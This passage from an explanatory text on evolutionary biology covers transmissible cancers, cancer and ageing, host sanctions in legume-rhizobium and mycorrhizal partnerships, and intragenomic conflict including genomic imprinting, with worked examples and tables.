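A facial tumour spreads among Tasmanian devils when they bite one another. An immune system usually rejects tissue from another individual because the two differ in certain surface proteins, known as the major histocompatibility complex. Ågren and colleagues report that devils vary so little in these proteins that rejection is weak. The tumour threatens the species, though the devils seem to be evolving resistance.

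Dogs pass a venereal tumour to one another during mating, and its cells descend from a dog that lived thousands of years ago. Soft-shell clams have a cancer of blood-like cells. Aktipis and colleagues report that it can affect up to 95% of the clams in some populations in autumn and about 10% the rest of the year. In 2015 Michael Metzger and colleagues found that cancer cells from different clams were closely related to one another but not to their hosts, which means the cells themselves had spread between clams.

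The shared-fate explanation predicts these cases when part of a body can spread by a route other than the body's own reproduction. In such cases, immune rejection also prevents one body's cells from exploiting another body, as do the recognition genes that keep *Neurospora* threads from fusing with genetically different ones.

### Whether a cell can cheat if its line dies

Some biologists object to calling ordinary cancer cells cheaters, because a tumour cell's line ends with its host and so, in the long run, leaves no more descendants than the normal cells around it. Transmissible cancers, which spread from one host to another, are very rare exceptions.

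Gardner (2024), in *Multilevel Selection and Cancer*, states the objection with Price's equation. Let ε be the *reproductive value* of body cells, meaning their share of the ancestry of distant future generations. The total effect of natural selection is then

(1 − ε) × (selection among germline cells) + ε × (selection among body cells)

Each bracket includes selection both within and between organisms. If ε is zero, the second part disappears however fast a tumour grows. Gardner accepts that transmissible cancers make ε slightly greater than zero, but considers the difference negligible. He concludes that cancer involves no conflict between cell and organism in the sense that matters for long-term evolution.

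In *Cancer and the Levels of Selection*, Okasha (2021) calls such arguments powerful but thinks the idea of conflict can survive them, for example if Leo Buss was right about the part that conflict between cells played in the origin of bodies. In his reply to Gardner, Okasha describes cancer as two separate processes, the evolution of cells within a lifetime and the evolution of organisms over generations. Each can affect the other without both contributing to the same long-term change.

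Aktipis and colleagues avoid part of the problem by defining cheating as a breakdown of shared rules that gives a cell an advantage, without implying that the cell has an evolved strategy. Under that definition, a tumour cell cheats even though its line will die out. Gardner's point still matters because a tumour's adaptations disappear with the host. Each new cancer has to evolve them again, while the body's defences can improve from one generation to the next.

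The term "policing" best fits the body's controls on its cells where a mutant cell can pass its genes to the next generation, as it can in a plant, in a fused *Botryllus* colony or among the sperm-producing stem cells of the testis. In the other tissues of animals that set aside their germline early, these controls are more like a defence against disease.

### Why the controls fail in old age

Cancer becomes more common with age partly because natural selection for the body's defences against it weakens with age. Suppose a gene prevents a fatal cancer in 1% of the women who carry it, and women have two children on average. If the cancer would kill a woman before she has had any children, the gene increases the average number of children by 1%. If it would kill her at 40, when she can expect only another 0.1 children, the increase is 0.05%. At 60 the increase is close to zero, though the gene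 may still be favoured if she would have helped her children and grandchildren.

Dujon and colleagues point out that defences against cancer also use energy and involve trade-offs with other functions. If this gene reduced fertility by 0.1%, it would spread if the cancer developed early in life but not if it developed at 40. Selection therefore favours bodies that stay free of cancer long enough to reproduce, but does little to prevent cancer afterwards.

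Unlike the end-game reasoning that Axelrod and Hamilton extended to cancers caused by latent viruses, this explanation does not require cells to change their behaviour as the body nears death. An ordinary body cell's descendants die with the body, whatever its age. A gene that made such cells multiply in old age would gain no extra copies in the next generation, so selection could not favour it for that reason.

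Mutations also accumulate throughout life, starting well before reproduction ends. Lawson and colleagues found that cells in the mouth lining steadily gain about 18 to 23 single-letter DNA changes per year. Ageing may also change which mutants have an advantage. *Cancer as a disease of old age* describes experiments in which mouse oesophagus cells that had lost p53 had no advantage in healthy young tissue but gained one after low doses of radiation.

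## Sanctions and partner choice between plants and their root symbionts

Unlike most tumours, which die with the body they grew in, the microbes in a plant's roots can outlive the plant. Legumes such as peas, beans and clover house soil bacteria called *rhizobia*, which *fix* nitrogen, turning nitrogen gas from the air into ammonia that the plant can use. Most land plants also have *arbuscular mycorrhizal fungi*, whose threads extend from inside the root into the soil and bring in phosphorus. In return, the plant gives both kinds of microbe carbon compounds that it makes by photosynthesis.

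Each generation of plants gets its root symbionts mostly from the soil. Mitochondria and chloroplasts, whose ancestors were also free-living, now reach the next generation only inside their host's offspring. But a rhizobium's descendants can return to the soil and infect any suitable root nearby, whether or not its host plant set seed.

Rhizobia live in *nodules*, small growths on the root. One nodule usually contains the descendants of a single bacterium, but one plant can house many strains. Westhoek, Field and colleagues (2017), in *Policing the legume-Rhizobium symbiosis*, counted an average of 183 nodules per pea plant. Suppose each nodule has a different strain and the plant shares its sugar equally among them. A strain that fixes more nitrogen uses its own energy to do so, but gets less than 1% of the extra sugar that the plant gives its nodules in return. A strain that fixes none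 saves that energy and loses almost no sugar. Kinship cannot make up for this, because the plant and the bacteria are unrelated. Cooperation can last only if what a strain receives depends on how much nitrogen it supplies.

### Four explanations

Biologists have proposed four ways in which this dependence could arise, including reciprocity, partner choice and sanctions. Reciprocity requires the partners to meet often enough for tit-for-tat to benefit them. In *partner choice*, as Westhoek and colleagues define it, the host detects a good partner before the relationship begins. In a *sanction*, the host lowers the fitness of a partner that delivers too little once the relationship has begun. Some authors use "partner choice" for sanctions too.

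In *partner fidelity feedback*, a healthier host automatically returns more to its symbionts, so a symbiont that helps its host also helps itself. Harvard Gazette's *I'll get mine, Jack* (2010) explains this view by comparing a cheating symbiont to infertile soil. The plant invests less in either, and needs no special response to cheats. *Let the Right One In* distinguishes sanctions from feedback by their origin. A host response is a sanction if it evolved to maintain the partnership, and feedback if the host already had it as a general response to setbacks.

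| | What happens | What would single it out |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | Each partner responds to the other's earlier conduct | A partner that once withheld gets worse treatment even after it supplies as much as its rivals |
| Partner choice | The host admits some strains and excludes others | Good strains occupy a larger share of the nodules than of the surrounding soil |
| Sanctions | The host cuts resources to a poor partner already inside | The host treats a poor partner worse than an equally unproductive part of its own body |
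| Partner fidelity feedback | The host invests wherever the return is best | The host treats both alike, and drops good partners when it can get the nutrient more cheaply elsewhere |

### Soybean nodules without nitrogen

In 2003 Toby Kiers and colleagues tested the sanctions hypothesis in soybeans. Strains that fix little nitrogen may differ from good ones in other ways too, so the researchers took a good strain and nearly stopped it from fixing nitrogen. They replaced the air around the roots with a mixture of argon and oxygen that contained only about 0.03% nitrogen gas, which they estimated cut fixation to about 1% of normal.

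The researchers treated whole plants, half of a root system, or a single nodule, and compared each with controls in ordinary air. If the plants had not responded, the bacteria that spent no energy on fixing nitrogen should have multiplied more. Instead, their reproductive success fell by about half, and they survived less well in sand over the next five months.

Plants seem to sanction non-fixing bacteria by limiting their oxygen. Within 48 hours, the non-fixing nodules let in less oxygen and contained less of it. If the plant had mainly cut the sugar supply, the bacteria would have respired less and the oxygen level inside should have risen. A shortage of nitrogen is unlikely to explain the bacteria's poor growth, because the researchers calculated that even 1% of normal fixation would have let the bacteria quadruple during the ten days of the single-nodule experiment.

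Sanctions also appear to vary with how much nitrogen the bacteria fix. When researchers later held fixation in soybeans at about 1%, 17%, 33%, 50% or 100% of its potential, the bacteria's fitness rose with the amount they fixed. This sensitivity matters because a strain that is only slightly less helpful may gain by putting the resources it saves into its own reproduction, as Oono, Muller and colleagues (2020) point out in *How do less‐expensive nitrogen alternatives affect legume sanctions on rhizobia?*

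### No partner choice at the point of entry

Westhoek and colleagues tested whether peas can keep out poor strains. They disabled a gene essential for nitrogen fixation to make two strains that were otherwise identical, and marked each with a different dye. They then exposed roots to mixtures of fixing and non-fixing bacteria in ratios of about 1:10, 1:1 and 10:1. The fixing strain's share of nodules matched its share of the mixture almost exactly, with a slope of 0.99. A slope of 1 is expected if the plants don't choose between strains.

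The plants did respond after the nodules had formed. Fixing nodules averaged 1.20 mm² in area, while non-fixing ones were 0.68 mm² smaller, less than half the size. This experiment used ordinary air, which also removes the doubt that the soybean plants might have been responding to their unusual atmosphere.

Plants sanction rhizobia after nodules form because the bacteria switch on their nitrogen-fixing genes only once inside, so a plant cannot tell at the root surface how well they will perform. A plant that relied on some other signal would also be vulnerable to strains that give the signal and then fix nothing. Responding to the nitrogen itself works against any mutation that stops fixation.

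*Stabilizing mechanisms in a legume-rhizobium mutualism* (2009) came to the opposite conclusion, reporting early recognition of beneficial strains and no sign of sanctions in nodule size. Westhoek and colleagues object that studies reporting partner choice have rarely used otherwise identical strains. A strain may form more nodules because it swims or sticks to roots better. Legumes do exclude many bacteria through an exchange of chemical signals, but this probably serves to keep out pathogens or to match a plant with suitable strains, and it cannot exclude a good strain that has just mutated into a bad one.

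### Whether plants compare their partners

Mediocre strains are common in fields and complete non-fixers are rare, so in 2021 Westhoek, Laura Clark and others engineered a strain that fixed about 30% as much nitrogen as a good one. The University of Oxford's *Pea plants make smart investment decisions that could help inform sustainable agriculture* (2021) reports that the plants supported this intermediate strain when the only alternative was a non-fixer, but cut it off when a good strain was available.

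Plants also respond more strongly to non-fixing strains when a fixing strain is available. In *Managing Friends and Foes*, a study of 13,219 pea nodules, fixing nodules were 21% larger than non-fixing ones when each plant had only one strain. When plants had both, fixing nodules were 35% larger than in single-strain plants and non-fixing ones were 20% smaller, which made the fixing nodules about twice the size of the non-fixing ones.

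Underwood, Jorrin and colleagues (*Pea plants conditionally sanction less effectively fixing rhizobia*, 2026) examined the bacteria inside the nodules. In peas, some of the bacteria in a nodule swell into *bacteroids*, which fix nitrogen but can no longer reproduce. Only the undifferentiated bacteria can return to the soil. After 28 days, nodules with the intermediate strain had far fewer bacteroids if the plant also had a good strain. They had no fewer undifferentiated bacteria, but these were smaller, which is a sign of starvation. In the earlier experiment, the number of undifferentiated bacteria had collapsed by day 56. If many of them return to the soil before the collapse, the sanction harms them less than the shrunken nodules suggest.

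The plant could produce this pattern without comparing strains. Underwood and colleagues think it is more likely to compare each nodule's output with the nitrogen status of the whole plant, but how a plant measures the output of a single nodule is still unknown.

### The contract-theory objection

Weyl, Frederickson and colleagues (2010), in *Economic contract theory tests models of mutualism*, argued that the textbook cases of sanctions are really partner fidelity feedback, in which the host does what benefits it most and any harm to the symbiont is incidental. Their argument borrows from the theory of employment contracts. An employer who cannot watch a worker can still deter shirking by committing in advance to dismiss anyone who produces too little, even when a dismissal costs more than it saves. A host sanction in this strict sense is a punishment that leaves the host worse off.

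The intermediate strain shows how hard the two are to tell apart. Suppose that a nodule costs the plant 3 units, and that a good strain fixes 10 units of nitrogen, an intermediate one 3 and a non-fixer none. A unit of nitrogen is worth less to a plant that already has plenty. The net return from each nodule is then as follows:

| Value of a unit of nitrogen | Good strain | Intermediate strain | Non-fixer |
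|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (plant short of nitrogen) | +17 | +3 | −3 |
| 0.5 (good nodules supply most of what it needs) | +2 | −1.5 | −3 |
| 0.2 (fertilized soil) | −1 | −2.4 | −3 |

The peas supported the intermediate strain when they had no better strain and dropped it when they did, as expected of a plant that keeps only nodules with a net benefit. Punishment in the strict sense would mean dropping a nodule that still gives the plant a net benefit, and none of these experiments shows a plant doing that.

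Weyl, Frederickson and colleagues consider the prediction in the bottom row the most telling. They write in *Reply to Kiers et al* (2011) that feedback predicts that plants will shut down nodules when they get enough nitrogen from the soil, even though the bacteria have not cheated, and plants do. Adding nitrate also made the soybeans' response to poor fixers more severe, as expected from the table.

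Weyl and colleagues also found, in a model of plants and symbionts evolving together, that punishment that reduces the punisher's own fitness is unlikely to evolve from scratch. One obstacle is that the punishing plant bears the whole loss, while the better bacteria that result can infect any of its neighbours.

Kiers and others replied in a letter that legumes distribute resources efficiently among partners of different quality, and that this affects the bacteria's fitness as a side effect. Weyl and colleagues agreed, but said they call this feedback where their critics call it a sanction. They also accepted that a plant can have many symbionts at once, because plants are modular. A plant can withdraw resources from one damaged shoot or root without affecting the rest, and it can treat a single nodule the same way. Jandér, Herre and Simms (2012) similarly describe the lower fitness of poor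 symbionts as a by-product of how plants allocate resources.

Much of the dispute, though not all, is about terminology. A by-product of the plant allocating its resources efficiently does not count as policing, even if it restrains cheats well, because it did not evolve for that purpose.

*Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula* (Chen, Raisin and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for a more specific response. The researchers disturbed the exchange in barrel medick, a small relative of alfalfa, using argon, nitrogen fertilizer, or bacteria that cannot fix nitrogen. In response to these bacteria, the plant repressed the functions that support the symbiosis and also switched on its defences, which goes beyond ending an unrewarding exchange. But plants had defences long before they had nodules, and a bacterium that takes carbon and returns nothing resembles a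 pathogen, so it remains open whether any part of the response evolved because of cheating rhizobia.

### Non-fixers that share a nodule

When a plant responds to whole nodules, a non-fixing strain can escape sanctions by sharing a nodule with a good one. Estimates of how often this happens vary widely. Westhoek and colleagues found both strains in about 2% of pea nodules, and the figure rose with the density of bacteria and with the chance that the two strains would meet. *Applying Reversible Mutations of Nodulation and Nitrogen-Fixation Genes to Study Social Cheating* reports about 40% when legumes received a normal strain of *Rhizobium etli* together with non-fixing mutants. The mutants had the advantage inside the mixed nodules.

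Underwood and colleagues examined 21 mixed pea nodules. The good strain and the non-fixer had similar numbers of bacteroids, and their host cells broke down at the same time, so the plant did not single out the cells with the non-fixer. It treated the mixed nodule like a mediocre one, with fewer bacteroids than a good nodule and more than a non-fixing one. They conclude that sharing a nodule does little to help a cheat avoid sanctions.

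That conclusion seems too strong. In terms of Price's equation, the plant's response to whole nodules acts on differences between groups. Within the mixed nodules, the non-fixing strain had significantly more of the undifferentiated bacteria, which are the ones that can leave descendants. Selection inside the nodule therefore favoured the non-fixing strain, and the fixing strain suffered because the other did not fix nitrogen. This would hardly matter if 2% of nodules were mixed, but it might if 40% were.

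Studies have found that other legumes, such as *Mimosa* and *Lotus*, shut down individual cells that contain poor strains, but a study of soybean found no difference between these cells and others. Findings on peas also conflict, because *Managing Friends and Foes* reports sanctions inside mixed pea nodules. Those sanctions weakened when aphids attacked the plant.

### How common cheaters are

Researchers made most of the cheaters in these experiments in a laboratory. A natural strain counts as a cheater only if it gains by giving the plant less. A strain that does little for a plant may instead be a poor match that does badly itself.

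Batstone, Burghardt and Heath (2022), in *Phenotypic and genomic signatures of interspecies cooperation and conflict*, looked for such a trade-off by pairing 191 natural bacterial strains with two lines of barrel medick. They found little sign of it. Genetic variants that benefited the bacteria tended to benefit the plant too. This may mean that the partners' interests seldom conflict, but the same pattern would appear if the plants' responses had already removed the benefit of cheating.

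In 2020 Rebecca Batstone and colleagues published a year-long evolution experiment in which they kept rhizobia on five lines of barrel medick that differ in how strongly they favour more beneficial strains. According to The Molecular Ecologist's *Hosts select symbionts for greater mutual benefit, an evolutionary experiment shows* (2020), the more beneficial of the starting strains quickly became more common on all five lines, including the less choosy ones. The evolved bacteria also helped the plant line they had evolved on more than they helped the other lines.

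The choosier lines did not do better than the others, as they should have if strong discrimination were the main thing keeping rhizobia helpful. This suggests that feedback or simple compatibility explains much of the rhizobia's helpfulness. However, the experiment followed strains that already differed in quality, and it was too short to show what happens when cheating mutants keep arising for thousands of generations.

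*Negotiation, Sanctions, and Context Dependency in the Legume-Rhizobium Mutualism* models plants and nodules as settling their rate of exchange by a process like bargaining. In this model, sanctions alone cannot keep cooperative strains in the population, because less cooperative strains always have an advantage overall. Partner fidelity feedback can keep them, given certain genetic correlations in the rhizobia. Choosiness in plants lasts only if mutation or migration keeps supplying poor partners. If it removed every poor strain, plants without it would do equally well and would save any resources it uses.

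### Carbon for phosphorus

Mycorrhizal partnerships differ from nodules because one root can host several fungi and one fungus can connect to several plants at the same time. Kiers and van der Heijden (2006), in *Mutualistic Stability in the Arbuscular Mycorrhizal Symbiosis*, point out that this 450-million-year-old partnership has none of the features thought to stabilize cooperation elsewhere.

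The best-known test is *Reciprocal rewards stabilize cooperation in the mycorrhizal symbiosis* (Kiers, Duhamel and colleagues, 2011). In its first part, described in MykoWeb's *Fair Trade Fungi*, the researchers gave barrel medick three species of *Glomus* fungi, one that readily supplied phosphorus and two that supplied less. They exposed the plants to carbon dioxide made with a heavy form of carbon, then measured how much of that carbon reached each fungus's RNA. More of it went to the species that readily supplied phosphorus.

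The three species of fungus differ in many ways besides how cooperative they are, so the researchers also used root cultures (roots grown in dishes without a shoot), where they could vary the phosphorus or sugar supply while keeping the species constant. The roots sent more carbon to the parts of the fungus that had more phosphorus to supply. In the reverse test, the fungus passed more phosphorus to the roots that supplied more sugar. The plant ecologist Alastair Fitter told The Scientist that this contradicts the widely held view that the plant controls the partnership.

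Outside such dishes, the flows of carbon and nutrients do not always match. In 2012 Florian Walder and colleagues grew flax and sorghum joined by one fungal network. Flax supplied little of the carbon but got up to 94% of the nitrogen and phosphorus that the network delivered, while sorghum supplied a great deal of carbon and got little in return. *Digging Deeper* describes a pine experiment with another type of fungus, in which root tips with more nitrogen received more carbon whether or not they had a fungus. The tree may send carbon wherever nitrogen is plentiful, which is the general-allocation argument again. *Mechanisms of cooperation in the plants-arbuscular mycorrhizal fungi-bacteria continuum* discusses both the idea of a market and the "surplus carbon" hypothesis, in which a plant short of nutrients takes in more carbon than it can use for growth and the fungus gets the excess.

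Newer measurements support some form of exchange. *Carbon–phosphorus exchange rate constrains density–speed trade-off in arbuscular mycorrhizal fungal growth* used robotic imaging and machine learning to follow entire fungal networks as they grew, and estimated carbon and phosphorus flows from the networks' size and shape. The carbon a fungus received was proportional to the phosphorus it delivered. The ratio was the same for different fungal strains on one host, even though the strains grew very differently.

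A fixed ratio is enough to make supplying phosphorus worthwhile, since a fungus that brings in twice as much gets twice the carbon. The root only has to release carbon where phosphorus arrives, without telling one fungus from another. This result therefore counters the objection that carbon does not track phosphorus, at least in dishes, but it does not rule out the general-allocation interpretation. We can also infer little from it about the flax and sorghum, where two plants of different species shared a fungus.

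The fungus has some leverage too. Whiteside, Werner and colleagues (2019), in *Mycorrhizal Fungi Respond to Resource Inequality by Moving Phosphorus*, tracked phosphorus inside fungal networks and saw it move from rich patches to poor ones, where roots are likely to give more for it. Fungi may also reduce how much phosphorus a plant takes up by itself. In the model from *Restricting mutualistic partners to enforce trade reliance*, this keeps trade going where it would otherwise collapse. Without this restriction, a plant that can feed itself sends less carbon, the fungus then sends less phosphorus, and trade shrinks until it stops.

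### How close these partnerships come to a repeated game

A pea plant and the bacteria in its root nodules exchange carbon and nitrogen continuously for weeks, which meets reciprocity's condition of repeated interaction. The other conditions are harder to identify.

| | Legumes and rhizobia | Plants and mycorrhizal fungi |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of past conduct | None known, since the plant responds to current output | None known on either side |
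| Able to withdraw | The plant only | Both |
| What changes in response | Mainly the numbers of each strain | Behaviour within a lifetime, and probably numbers |

A sanctioned nodule stays small, so its condition reflects its history, but that is a weak form of memory. Under tit-for-tat, the plant would also stop sanctioning a nodule that resumed fixing nitrogen. A direct test would be to restore nitrogen to a soybean nodule after the argon treatment and see whether its oxygen supply recovers, but none of these experiments did this.

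A plant can starve its rhizobia of oxygen, and they can do nothing in return, according to Discover's *The world's biggest market, and it's underground*. A mutant that does not fix nitrogen cannot start doing so when the plant cuts its supply, whereas a cleaner fish that has lost a client by biting it can behave better next time. The mutant instead leaves fewer descendants, and the next plant meets a slightly better mixture of bacteria. This is natural selection imposed by the host, and in that respect it resembles the removal of a mutant cell from a tissue more than a reply in a game.

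Mycorrhizal fungi and plant roots come closer to reciprocity, since each can send less when the other does. But Hammerstein and Noë (2016), in *Biological trade and markets*, explain that the option of switching to a better partner can keep partners from cheating. A plant or fungus can choose by comparing current offers, without remembering who cheated before. To distinguish reciprocity from such a market, an experimenter could have one of two fungi withhold phosphorus for a while and then let both supply the same amount. If the root still sent less carbon to the fungus that had withheld phosphorus, that would be evidence of reciprocity, whereas a market would be a sufficient explanation if the root treated them alike.

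## How far an organism acts as one agent

Biologists expect a mouse to act as one agent, but not a pea plant and its rhizobia, which remain separate organisms however well they cooperate. The *paradox of the organism* is that organisms seem to act as coherent wholes with purposes of their own, even though selfish genetic elements and cancer cells can gain by undermining them from within. Patten, Schenkel and Ågren (2023), in *Adaptation in the face of internal conflict*, attribute this coherence to aligned interests (shared fate), enforcement (policing) and the limits of the selfish elements' own strategies.

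The paradox matters because much of biology assumes that organisms behave as if maximizing their fitness. Researchers use this assumption to predict how animals forage, choose mates and care for their young, and Scott and West call the approach phenomenally successful.

Patten and colleagues separate selfish genetic elements that distort transmission from those that distort traits. The fly chromosome SD distorts transmission by killing rival sperm, and any harm to the fly is a side effect. A mitochondrial gene that stops a plant from making pollen distorts a trait, and gains from the extra seeds the plant makes instead. Trait distorters more directly challenge the idea that an organism is a single maximizer, because they shift its behaviour or form towards what benefits one part of the genome.

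### When genes in one body have different interests

Gardner and Úbeda (2017), in *The meaning of intragenomic conflict*, start from *inclusive fitness*, which counts a gene's effects on the reproduction of its carrier and of the carrier's relatives, each weighted by relatedness. If a change in the carrier's phenotype alters the reproduction of individual *j* by Δ*α*ⱼ, a gene's inclusive fitness changes by

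Δ*H* = Σ *r*ⱼΔ*α*ⱼ

For an act that lowers the carrier's fitness by *c* and raises a relative's by *b*, the change in inclusive fitness, Δ*H*, is *rb* − *c*, as in Hamilton's rule. *Intragenomic conflict* occurs when the same change has a positive Δ*H* for one gene and a negative Δ*H* for another in the same individual. Genes with higher inclusive fitness leave more copies, so over time genes look as if they were trying to raise it, though they have no literal aims.

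Two genes in one body can differ in Δ*H* for three reasons. They may come from different ancestors (*origin conflict*), have different chances of reaching particular descendants (*destination conflict*), or tend to occur in different kinds of carrier (*situation conflict*). Gardner and Úbeda illustrate all three with a male's X chromosome and his *autosomes*, the chromosomes other than X and Y. The last two columns show how large *c*/*b* can be before selection on each gene turns against the trait.

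| Conflict | Trait | Autosomal gene | X-linked gene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Helping his mother's offspring by other fathers | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Destination | Caring for his daughters | 1/2 | 1 |
| Situation | An ornament that endangers either sex but wins mates only for males | 1/2 | 1/3 |

In the first case, a male's X always comes from his mother, so each of her other offspring has an even chance of carrying a copy. An autosomal gene has only an even chance of having come from her, so its relatedness to them is half as great. If the male gives up one offspring so that these half-siblings have three more, Δ*H* is 3 × ½ − 1 = +0.5 for the X-linked gene and 3 × ¼ − 1 = −0.25 for the autosomal one. In the second case, he passes his X to every daughter but a given autosomal copy to only half of them. In the third case, two-thirds of all X chromosomes are in females, so the ornament harms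 an X-linked gene that acts the same way in both sexes more often than it helps it.

This definition is wider than Cosmides and Tooby's, which depends on genes having different routes of inheritance, because it also covers conflict between two autosomal genes with fair transmission if one came from the mother and the other from the father. But it is narrower than the definition Laurence Hurst and colleagues proposed in 1996, under which genes conflict if the spread of one favours another with the opposite effect. For example, if a new mutation makes animals that were smaller than the optimum slightly too large, selection will favour a gene that reduces size a little, but this only fine-tunes the organism.

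A body must divide its resources between survival and reproduction, but this trade-off is not a conflict. Bourke points out that somatic and germline cells in a clonal body have the same optimum for this division, apart from new mutations.

Most genes are autosomal and fairly transmitted, and act the same way whichever parent they came from. Gardner and Úbeda find relatively little scope for conflict among these genes, whereas X-linked genes may be in several conflicts at once.

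### Genomic imprinting

A cell uses both copies of most genes. How much it uses each copy of an *imprinted* gene depends on which parent the copy came from, and often one copy is silent. The leading explanation for imprinting is the kinship theory, which David Haig developed from the early 1990s.

The theory builds on Robert Trivers's account of conflict between parents and offspring, which *Troubled sleep* summarizes. Suppose extra investment gives one child a benefit *B* and imposes a loss *C* on the mother's other children. A gene in the mother is equally likely to be in any child, so selection on it favours the investment if *B* > *C*. A gene in the child receives the whole benefit but shares only a fraction *r* of the loss, so selection on it favours the investment if *B* > *rC*.

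The value of *r* depends on which parent the child's gene came from. A copy from the mother has an even chance of being in each of her other children. If those children have other fathers, a copy from this child's father is in none of them. Selection on the paternal copy therefore favours taking more from the mother than selection on the maternal copy does.

Kennedy and Higginson (2025), in *Brinkmanship in intragenomic conflict*, modelled two offspring that divide a mother's resources. If a fetus takes a share *y*, it gains 1 − (1 − *y*)², so each extra unit is worth less than the last, and the later sibling gains in the same way from what remains. The best share for a gene in the fetus is where a little more would add as much to the fetus as it subtracts from the sibling, weighted by *r*:

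2(1 − *y*) = 2*ry*, so *y* = 1/(1 + *r*)

| Gene | *r* to the sibling, relative to the fetus | Best share for the fetus |
|---|---|---|
| In the mother | 1 | 1/2 |
| Maternal copy in the fetus | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Gene in the fetus that acts the same whichever parent it came from | 1/4 | 4/5 |
| Paternal copy in the fetus, if the sibling has a different father | 0 | 1 |

The theory also predicts which copy of a gene falls silent. If the gene promotes growth, selection on the maternal copy favours less of the gene's product. As the maternal copy becomes less active, selection favours a more active paternal copy, until the maternal copy is silent. Biologists call this the *loudest voice prevails* principle. If the gene restrains growth, the paternal copy should be silent.

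Two mouse genes match this prediction. *Igf2* makes a growth factor, and in most fetal tissues only the paternal copy is active. *Igf2r* makes a receptor that removes this growth factor, and mainly the maternal copy is active. In 1991 Thomas DeChiara, Elizabeth Robertson and Argiris Efstratiadis reported that pups that inherited a disabled *Igf2* from their father grew to about 60% of normal size, while those that inherited one from their mother grew normally. In later experiments, pups that inherited a disabled *Igf2r* from their mother were about 25–30% heavier than normal, and most died around birth. Disabling *Igf2* as well rescued these pups, so the overgrowth and deaths came largely from excess growth factor.

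These experiments show that the two genes have opposite effects and opposite imprints, but not how the imprints evolved. *Empirical testing of hypotheses about the evolution of genomic imprinting in mammals* describes a rival theory, in which imprinting evolves because some traits benefit one sex and harm the other. Fathers have reproduced successfully as males, so their versions of the genes for such traits should suit sons, and mothers' versions should suit daughters. If large size benefits males more than females, sons should use their paternal copies of size genes and daughters their maternal ones. *Igf2* and *Igf2r* fit this theory poorly, because both affect size but have opposite imprints, and each has the same imprint in sons and daughters. The kinship theory, however, does not easily explain why most humans use both copies of *IGF2R*.

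In the model of *Evolution of Genomic Imprinting with Biparental Care*, selection on a child's maternal copy of a gene depends on the effects on the mother's future offspring, and selection on the paternal copy depends on the effects on the father's. If the father provides care after birth and the child's demands reduce what he can give his other offspring, selection on the paternal copy favours some restraint too.

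### What imprinting conflict costs the organism

Conflict between maternal and paternal gene copies need not move the organism away from its optimum. Gardner and Úbeda note that averaging the two copies' interests gives exactly the individual's optimum, which is a share of 4/5 in the table above. The organism departs from this optimum if one copy's interests prevail, as happens under the loudest-voice principle when a single gene controls the trait.

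Several genes affect growth, however, and Kennedy and Higginson ask what happens when all the maternal copies oppose all the paternal ones. They use the game theorist Thomas Schelling's example of two climbers, roped together on a ledge, who quarrel over food. Either can step closer to the edge to make the other give in, but if one falls, both do. In a fetus, the two sides escalate through higher activity of genes that push growth up or down, which can disrupt development. In the model, this damage is *λk²*, where *k* is the average escalation of the two sides and *λ* is how risky escalation is.

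If the siblings have different fathers and the later one gains nothing from harm to the fetus, the fetus ends up with a share of 4/5 at any value of *λ*. This is the share that a single maximizer would take. But the fetus still pays for the escalation:

| Riskiness *λ* | Average escalation *k* | Fitness lost to damage | Loss as a share of the fetus's gain from resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.044 | 4.6% |
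| 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.015 | 1.5% |

A conflict does less damage when escalating it is riskier, because it stops sooner. A biologist who measured only how much the fetus takes would see a perfectly unified organism and miss the damage done by the conflict that set that amount.

If the mother can redirect resources from a failed pregnancy to a later one, harm to the fetus is a smaller loss for the gene copies it inherited from her, since the later sibling may carry them too. Those copies can then evolve to escalate further. If she can redirect all of the resources, the fetus's share falls to 3/4. These numbers depend on the assumed costs and on treating each set of copies as a single player. Kennedy and Higginson call for experiments on how much risk such escalation adds.

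Accidents also do more harm when genes push strongly in opposite directions. Frank and Crespi argue in *Pathology from evolutionary conflict* that disease can follow when something disturbs the balance between opposed genes. The pups without a working maternal *Igf2r* are an example, since they usually died instead of just growing to the size that best suits the paternal copies.

The way a genome organizes traits may limit the damage from conflict. *The geometry of evolutionary conflict* (2023) models a phenotype with two different optima. Some new mutations are beneficial if they bring the phenotype closer to one optimum, and others if they bring it closer to the other. The study found that conflict does much less harm when the design is modular, so that each mutation affects only a few traits. A struggle over growth is then less likely to damage the heart, for example.

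### Fitness unity and trait unity

Martijn Schenkel, Manus Patten and Arvid Ågren have proposed two measures of how far a whole counts as an individual. In *Major Reversions in Evolutionary Individuality*, Patten says that *fitness unity* measures the harm that internal conflict could do, and *trait unity* measures how much the best strategy differs from part to part. If a whole had complete unity of both kinds, its parts would share the same optimum and conflict among them could do it no harm.

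The imprinting model shows why one measure is not enough. The best share is 2/3 for the maternal copy and 1 for the paternal copy, and the fetus loses between 1.5% and 4.6% of its gain from resources in the two cases above.

Sex-ratio distortion involves a larger difference in optima. A male's X passes only to daughters, so the best outcome for an X-linked gene is all daughters, while his autosomal genes do equally well through sons and daughters if the sexes are equally common. Suppose a driving X causes a male to have ten daughters instead of five sons and five daughters. In a population with equal numbers of each sex, his autosomal genes lose nothing. Once the driving X has spread until there are four females for every male, a son has on average four times as many offspring as a daughter. Five of each are then worth 5 + 20 = 25 daughters, so the male with ten daughters has lost 60% of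 his reproduction, although the X-linked optimum is the same in both populations.

Patten argues that severe conflict can reverse a major transition. Cells might return to living alone, or the body might stay physically intact but lose its unity of purpose. The body would then be a compromise among competing *subagents*, parts that biologists can model as having goals of their own.

### Whether the organism is still a maximizer

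Scott and West, whose models showed suppressors stopping strong distorters, defend the view that organisms act as if to maximize their fitness. Theory based on individual fitness predicts sex ratios remarkably well across species, although many selfish elements distort them. Scott and West argue that this is because conflicts over traits usually end in favour of the majority of the genome. The success of the predictions supports their argument, but a conflict can reduce the organism's fitness even when the trait matches the individual's optimum, as the fetus's share does in Kennedy and Higginson's model.

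Fromhage and Jennions (2019), in *The Strategic Reference Gene*, try to define this majority interest. They imagine a *reference gene* that is present in the organism, rare in the population, fairly transmitted and hardly ever active. Because it is almost never active in several relatives at once, its success depends on the effect of one individual changing its behaviour while everyone else's stays the same. The phenotype that leaves the most copies of this gene maximizes the organism's own offspring plus its effects on relatives' offspring, weighted by relatedness.

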